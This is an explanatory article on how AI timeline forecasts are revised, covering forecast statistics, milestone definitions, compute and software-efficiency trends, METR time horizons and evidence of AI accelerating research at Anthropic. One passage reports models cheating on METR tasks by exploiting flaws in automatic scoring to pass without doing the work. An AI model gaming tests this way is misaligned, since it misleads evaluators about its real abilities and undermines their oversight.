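# Revising AI timeline forecasts when the measured rate of progress changes

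## What a timeline forecast is and what it means to revise one

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence. Forecasters express it in probabilities, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Philanthropic funders have commissioned such forecasts to help decide how much to spend on AI risk, and how soon. The best-known recent ones come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a dated scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a year. The group has changed its dates several times since. Zvi Mowshowitz reported on his blog, thezvi, that in November 2026 Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, moved his median date for AI that can replace human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027.

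A three-year move like Lifland's can mean that AI progressed faster than the forecaster expected. Forecasters have also moved their dates by that much after finding mistakes in their calculations, or after deciding to forecast a different event.

### One belief, three dates

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks that some milestone will arrive in one of seven years, with these probabilities:

| Arrival year | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 | 2100 |
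|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Running total | 25% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 95% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median is 2032, the first year by which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is mid-2038. The three differ because the distribution has a long right tail, since the milestone cannot arrive before today but may take many decades. If the last 5% of the probability moves from 2100 to 2200, the mean moves five years later, while the median and mode stay the same. If the forecast puts any probability on "never", it has no mean, which is a good reason to report medians.

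Real forecasts have this shape. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, while the last two are more than fifty years apart.

The mode is the most sensitive of these numbers to small changes in the forecast. If the forecaster in the example moves six percentage points from 2028 to 2030, the mode moves two years later and the median stays the same. The median does move if 2028 passes without the forecast event. The forecaster then removes that year and scales up the probabilities for the rest, which moves the median three years later, to 2035, although the forecaster still holds every other opinion that went into the table.

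Mixing up the mode and the median caused some confusion in the press. By the time *AI 2027* came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland later said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it, which is a weaker claim than even odds by that year. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported the difference as a delay.

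The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares medians with medians. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. His forecast did move later, by about two and a half years, but this is less than the gap between the old mode and the new median. Newspapers had also reported a third statistic, the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ considerably from the median of the thousands of simulations the model runs with varied inputs.

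### Until what?

"AGI by 2030" has no fixed meaning until someone defines AGI. The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term with narrower milestones, three of which come up repeatedly in discussions of AI timelines.

An **Automated Coder (AC)** exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model makes this testable in principle by requiring that work proceed as fast with only the AI, using 5% of the company's computing power, as with only human coders.

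A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** must do that and also match people at research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It must perform as well as a company whose researchers are all as good as its best one.

**Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The working test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. When the group still uses "AGI" in its charts, it means TED-AI.

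An older milestone, transformative AI, is defined only by its effects. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, described it in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. Her test was economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

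The date depends heavily on the choice of milestone. At the turn of 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI. A reader who compared the TED-AI median with his SAR date of November 2026 would think his forecast had moved eight years earlier, though much of that gap comes from comparing two different events. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, shows a larger gap, with medians of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that outperform people at every task could do every job, so the later date makes little sense if taken literally. Some of the 69-year gap must come from how respondents reacted to the wording, and the same survey found large effects from other changes of wording.

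Mowshowitz lists further endpoints that people may mean when they talk about timelines: an impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and human extinction. A forecast also needs to state its conditions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) settled that they do not, and that they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects regulation to slow development should therefore expect the milestones later than the published medians.

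### The quantities behind the dates

Most quantitative forecasts track how much goes into AI systems and what comes out. The usual measure of input is effective compute:

E = C × S

Here C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and S is software efficiency relative to a base year. If better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with a third of the operations, S has tripled. Taking logarithms of E = C × S gives log E = log C + log S, so the growth rates of compute and software efficiency add.

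*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that compute grew about 3.6-fold a year and software efficiency about 3.0-fold, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year (the factors don't multiply exactly because of rounding). In powers of ten, compute added 0.56 a year and software 0.48, for a total slightly above one.

The formula is a simplification. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better software, so C and S do not grow independently. Calculating S also requires choosing a test, because "the same capability" has to mean the same score on something. The AI Futures Project makes this point itself, and adds that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught".

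Three measures of output do most of the work in current forecasts.

- The **time horizon**, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced, is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. It says nothing about how long the model itself takes, or how long it can run unattended.
- The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** is a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. The AI Futures Project models ECI as a straight-line function of log E, so that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.
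- **Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, which is why forecasters extrapolate the quantity uplift minus 1.

Coding uplift and the acceleration of AI progress as a whole are different, though easy to confuse. Engineers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to finish, and someone still has to decide which experiments to run.

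### Four reasons a date can move

The obvious reason to revise a forecast is new data. In 2021 Lifland's median for AGI was about 2060. By July 2022 he had moved it to about 2050, explaining that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks that test mathematics and general knowledge. A year that passes without the milestone being reached is also new data.

A forecaster can also revise a forecast by reading old data differently. The AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up software research in 2025, when *AI 2027* opens, and a lower starting point leaves further to go.

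Changes to the model can outweigh both. The group's December 2025 model put coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did, and the group attributes most of the shift to better modelling. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. In the group's breakdown of a five-year difference, only about 0.6 years came directly from slower-than-predicted growth in the 80% time horizon, a measured trend.

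The last reason is a change of milestone. In that same release, the group replaced its earlier headline event, the superhuman coder, with AC. A superhuman coder had to match a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous. AC is easier to reach, so the same view of AI progress implies an earlier date for it.

Only new data are evidence about the world. A forecaster who finds a bug is right to move the date, and the new date deserves more trust than the old one, but a reader would be wrong to take the move as a sign that AI has slowed down. A small shift may have no reason behind it. Cotra has said that her own probabilities varied with the day and with how someone phrased the question.

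### Cotra's forecast of 2020 and her revision of 2022

Cotra's work shows how these reasons mix in practice. Her 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much effective compute it would take to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford that much. She based the compute estimate on biological anchors, including the computation of a human brain and the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her weight across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress until the available compute met the requirement.

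According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her median date for transformative AI was 2052, and she put the probability at 10% for 2031 and nearly 80% for the end of the century. Other accounts give the median as 2050 or 2053. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

Two years later her median was 2040, and her probability that the transformation would come by 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first was that she now thought a model that was easier to build could set off the same transformation. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting burst of AI progress would soon produce the other abilities.

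She also changed the model so that research funding and help from AI itself could speed up progress, which she had previously projected with simple trend lines. And she corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which was nearly ten times her original figure.

New data came lower on Cotra's list of reasons for revising her forecast. Scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already given that an 80% chance, so it changed her forecast only modestly. She estimated that everything she had seen and thought since 2020 was, taken together, about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. That factor of three combines new evidence with new thinking, so readers can't tell from it how much events had surprised her.

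One finding moved forecasts in opposite directions, depending on the forecasting method. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla research showed that developers had been training models on too little data for the models' size. Most people took this to mean cheaper progress and earlier dates. Cotra's method set the model's size by reference to the brain, so for her it meant more data to pay for and a later date.

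Her largest error was in S. She had assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, based mainly on one paper about image recognition, and said she had spent the least time on this part. Later data put the figure near 200%. Astral Codex Ten calculates that Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year when it actually grew 10.7-fold. The gap at issue is roughly twelve powers of ten, which would take about 22 years to close at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

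The post concludes that her original date no longer looks plausible. That seems right if AGI means very capable machines. But her stated milestone was a world economy doubling every two and a half years, and nothing that has happened by 2026 rules out reaching that in the 2050s.

The AI Futures Project still asks how much effective compute a milestone requires, but it now considers benchmark trends better evidence of the answer than comparisons with the brain. It began with METR's time horizon and added coding uplift and AI company revenue in 2026. A forecaster using this method no longer needs to estimate how much computation a brain performs, but does need to know how fast each of those trends is rising.

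## Measuring the rates of compute, software and capability progress

Forecasters have to estimate most growth rates from partial data. Training compute is the simplest case, and Epoch AI estimates that it grows about fivefold a year.

Researchers can work out the compute behind a single model in two ways. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of text it trained on, they use an approximation:

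C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer has described its hardware instead, researchers multiply the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

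Most leading companies now publish neither set of facts. Epoch AI has no published compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so anyone who applies the fivefold rate to this year assumes that an older trend has continued. Astral Codex Ten's account of Cotra's forecast used a lower rate of 3.6-fold a year. Over five years, compute grows about 600-fold at the lower rate and about 3,100-fold at the higher one.

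### Software efficiency

Software efficiency is harder to measure because researchers have to infer it by comparing how much compute models from different years used to reach the same score. If a 2024 model needed nine times as many operations as a 2026 model with the same score, efficiency rose ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

Older studies estimated about threefold a year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated between 16-fold and 60-fold for what it called catch-up progress.

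These estimates differ partly because they hold different measures of performance fixed. The older estimates use how well a model predicts text, which mainly reflects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of writing. Benchmark scores also depend on post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Post-training can raise a benchmark score a great deal with little extra compute, and benchmark-based estimates include that gain in software progress.

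Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The MIRI estimate groups models into capability bands and tracks the compute developers needed to reach each one. In some bands, that compute fell 16-fold to 26-fold a year. Developers who come later can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models, so they can reach an old level with little compute even if the leaders' own efficiency improves much more slowly. Multiplying the leaders' compute growth by the catch-up rate would therefore overstate the growth of effective compute at the frontier.

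Benchmarks also make new models look somewhat more efficient than they are, because developers are more likely to have tuned recent models to the tests and recent training data is more likely to contain the questions. Estimates based on text prediction mostly avoid this problem, but they miss most of what post-training adds.

Developers have also used more compute nearly every year, so it is statistically hard to tell how much of a higher score came from compute and how much from software that improved over the same period. If compute grows fivefold a year, the range that Ho and colleagues give for software progress implies that effective compute would grow fivefold a year at the bottom, 30-fold at their central estimate and 250-fold at the top. A thousandfold increase could therefore take anywhere from about fifteen months to more than four years. The bottom of the range would mean no software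 progress at all, which is hard to believe when small recent models outscore much larger old ones.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026 OpenAI published a series that tracks pretraining without anyone needing to know the compute or software efficiency. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers report the log-perplexity of their base models, the models as they stand after pretraining. To calculate it, a developer runs the model on unseen text and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower number means better prediction.

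Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his blog thezvi, describes a graph in which log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI's next internal model scores lower still. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further new abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Mowshowitz accepts the account but doubts that the number shows what caused the jump, since many other things were improving at the same time.

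If the flat stretch is real, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. A forecaster who measured effective compute from pretraining alone would have missed that progress and predicted a slow period while benchmark scores were climbing fast.

The flat stretch may, however, be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, also suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on.

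Comparing companies is difficult for the same reason. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test text. The score is close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with other tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring prediction per byte of text.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

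Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by measuring what finished models can do. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon.

METR first gives software and reasoning tasks to people with the right expertise and records how long they take. No single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds, while another has problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR can place all the tasks on one scale of human working time because the time a task takes a person strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

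METR then runs each model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, close to what METR found for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Then b is 1, so the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. The model would reach 95% success on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes.

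The critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50% is too low a bar for this reason, and asks for results at 95% or 99%. Those results would depend mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take hundreds of varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. If b is the same for every model, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate and differ only in level. METR's results come fairly close to this.

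### One chart, several doubling times

The doubling time depends on which models go into the fit. METR's table of January 2026 supports three quite different rates:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 21 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 14 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |

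A long window includes more models, so its estimate is steadier, but it averages over years in which developers built AI differently. A short window reflects current methods, but two or three releases can change its estimate a lot. When METR first suggested in 2025 that progress had sped up, it had six data points for the faster trend.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days over the full history, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not dramatically, faster than before. Five months later, METR's fit to models since 2024 gave a much faster rate.

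Some of that difference came from the tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced its original test suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1, which had more long tasks and left out some flawed ones. For the same models, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one, equivalent to tenfold and 17-fold growth a year. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty, giving the two suites slightly different underlying trends, but it considers the new suite better overall.

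In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited new models that kept to the fast trend, which were evidence of recent progress, and two reasons that were not: the faster trend on TH1.1 and a closer analysis of older data.

In March 2026 METR also corrected a modelling error, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It changed the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, so over two years in which horizons doubled eight times, it lengthens the doubling time by only a few days.

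The recent rate might be temporary even if METR measured it accurately. In 2024 developers began to use much more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. They could increase this amount very quickly because it started as a small share of total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written in response to the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. A forecaster who accepts this would use the fast rate for the next year or so and a slower one after that.

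### When models outgrow the test

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. It estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is much wider above the estimate than below it because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little evidence of where its limit lay.

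The 12-hour estimate was double that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that nobody could tell whether the jump was real acceleration or a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein warned that when METR calls the measurement "extremely noisy, we really mean it". Cotra, who now works at METR, describes another source of error in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). For many of the longest tasks, METR had guessed how long a person would need instead of timing anyone.

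In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, she decided her forecast was much too conservative. A noisy measurement like this one can still justify a revision if it is far enough from what the forecaster expected.

METR reported Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* attributes this to the task suite, in which only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Treating 16 hours as the model's actual horizon would bias the fitted growth rate downwards if the true figure is higher. The 80% horizon, at about four hours, was still within the range of the tasks, so forecasters could keep using that series for longer.

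Some models cheat by obtaining a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring. This made METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. The estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is about a year and a half of AI progress at one doubling every four months.

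METR responded by testing models on tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about one working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, which is between the rates for the 2023 and 2024 windows in METR's January table. The slowdown that some expected from reinforcement learning had not appeared, though the change of tasks makes the comparison with January inexact.

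The new report also includes tasks that software cannot easily grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects these results to training, since reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to choose research directions well, and software cannot check those choices.

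### Index points per year

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less limited by any one test because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The two figures cover different periods and sets of models, so the gap between them is weak evidence of acceleration.

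Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 a score of 156.2, with an interval from 153.7 to 163.8, which is as wide as about nine months of progress at the usual rate. Rates calculated from only a few models can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September 2025 and GPT-5.4 scored 9.4 points more five months later, a rate of about 22 points a year. But Sonnet was Anthropic's mid-size model and GPT-5.4 was one of OpenAI's strongest, so the comparison mixes progress over time with a difference in size.

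Among the models that METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule of thumb, a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 points means one every 111 days. These are close to METR's own figures for models since 2023 and for its newest suite. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that have scores on both scales.

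Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection to all such rates. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that one ECI point is the same amount of improvement at 120 as at 160. Likewise, going from a one-hour time horizon to two hours might be easier or harder than going from one week to two. Stretching the top of a scale turns steady progress into accelerating progress without changing any model's rank. A measured rate therefore describes progress on that scale, and a forecaster who uses it also has to argue that the scale tracks the milestone.

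### What agents complete at work

The milestones for coding and research automation concern work inside AI companies. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that data from such work contradict the benchmark curves. OpenAI had published monthly success rates for its researchers' own tasks, and Google had released a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculated that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time was about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

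For comparison, Naam converted the models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons. The converted horizons were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied, so the gap was widening.

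The difference in level is large, but it does not by itself rule out early dates. At one doubling every four months, progress would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months. Some of the gap also comes from how each source defines the length of a task. METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this, and also that *AI 2027* had warned about the difference. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about three- and fourfold, which progress at the same rate would close in seven or eight months.

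His claim about slow growth is more important, because a lower growth rate delays the milestone however the forecaster defines task length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's logistic curve to the midpoints of these groups gives a rough estimate of growth at each success rate. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate would take more than a year and a half to double. The 80% values lie far below the range of the data, so they are much less reliable than the 50% values. Still, the calculation suggests that both sides could be right about growth, because OpenAI's agents became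 much more likely to complete long tasks while the length of task they could complete dependably barely changed.

Naam interprets this as a sign that real work is messier than a benchmark and that agents are not becoming reliable at it. Another possibility is that some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length or the agent's ability, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. Such failures reduce the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent's odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, and 15% of its tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which cuts its 80% horizon by 75%. Its 50% horizon falls by only about 30%. Naam says his conclusions hold after he adjusts for this problem, but his result depends on how many such failures there are, and nobody outside OpenAI can count them.

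OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed the tasks they gave agents between March and October as the agents improved. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit an agent. The choice of tasks could have a large effect, because OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. An agent given equal numbers of these two kinds of task would have a success rate of 52%. If 70% of its tasks were monitoring instead, the rate would rise to 63% with no change in the model.

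METR's tasks have no such drift, because METR gives every model the same suite, but they are less like real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: software can score every task, there are no other agents to work with or against, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom carry a heavy penalty. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Errors in these human times would shift every model's horizon, but they would distort the growth rate only if they were larger for long tasks than for short ones. That is a real possibility, because METR guessed the times for many of the longest tasks.

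Naam's data give good reason to doubt that a 16-hour benchmark horizon means 16 hours of dependable research work, and METR's new results on judgment support that doubt. Naam's data are weaker evidence about growth in the horizon, because they cover a few months at one company, with a changing set of tasks. METR's series is still the better guide to growth, provided that the forecaster allows for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work.

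## Deciding whether progress has sped up and how much of it AI has caused

A forecaster who sees a growth rate rise has to decide whether the underlying trend has changed and, if so, why. The cause affects what happens next. A better training method raises the rate until developers have exhausted its gains, but if AI is speeding up AI research, each better model may raise the rate again.

Progress had already sped up once, in 2024. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began rising faster around the time developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that growth in the best ECI score became about 90% faster. AI was doing little research at the time, so a near-doubling of the rate does not by itself show that AI caused the increase.

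### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a newer break comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute, staff surveys, counts of merged code and records of spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

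METR found that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

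METR had expected much less acceleration because new ideas get harder to find as a field advances and AI progress had depended on ever more compute. A large acceleration would therefore require some other input to grow very quickly. The internal evidence persuaded most of the METR staff on the project, though they still disagree about some of it.

METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. It thinks AI now causes most of the acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates AI's current share at around 80% and warns that this number is very uncertain.

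Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version of METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages in full, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. The attribution to AI is the hardest part to check because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

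### How firm the break is

Anthropic's unreleased models raise METR's estimate of the acceleration considerably, because a growth rate that covers only one year depends heavily on the last few scores. The company's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7x, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

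These internal models also make it harder to explain the data as a single jump. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on thezvi, thinks they rule that explanation out. He says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off step, with the same rate of progress before and after it.

The earlier rate is just as important, because 1.9x is a ratio. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal rate for that period would have been 25% higher than METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9x to about 1.5x. Some of the speed-up could then be Anthropic, a young company, catching up with its rivals. The industry-wide data partly fit this reading, because OpenAI's own index has risen only about a sixth faster since August 2025 than the best public ECI score has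 since late 2024.

AECI also consists mostly of tasks that software can check, where AI has improved most, so it may overstate overall progress. METR thinks progress could also be underestimated, because some growth rates appeared to have risen further in recent months and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

There is good evidence of some speed-up at Anthropic, since even the bottom of the confidence interval is 1.5x. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, because the interval does not account for the possibility that the baseline is unrepresentative or that the index favours certain tasks.

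### From 1.9x to 1.7x

METR's two numbers together show how much AI alone has sped up progress. At 1.9x, Anthropic makes 0.9 units of extra progress for every unit it would have made at the old rate. If AI causes 80% of the extra, it contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 units, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7x. Splitting the acceleration multiplicatively gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, likewise take METR's report to imply 1.7x, and base a large revision of their forecast on that figure.

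The result is quite sensitive to both inputs. If AI's share stays at 80%, the result is 1.2x with METR's low figure of 1.3x and 2.6x with its high figure of 3x. If the acceleration is 1.9x but AI causes only half of it, the result is 1.45x.

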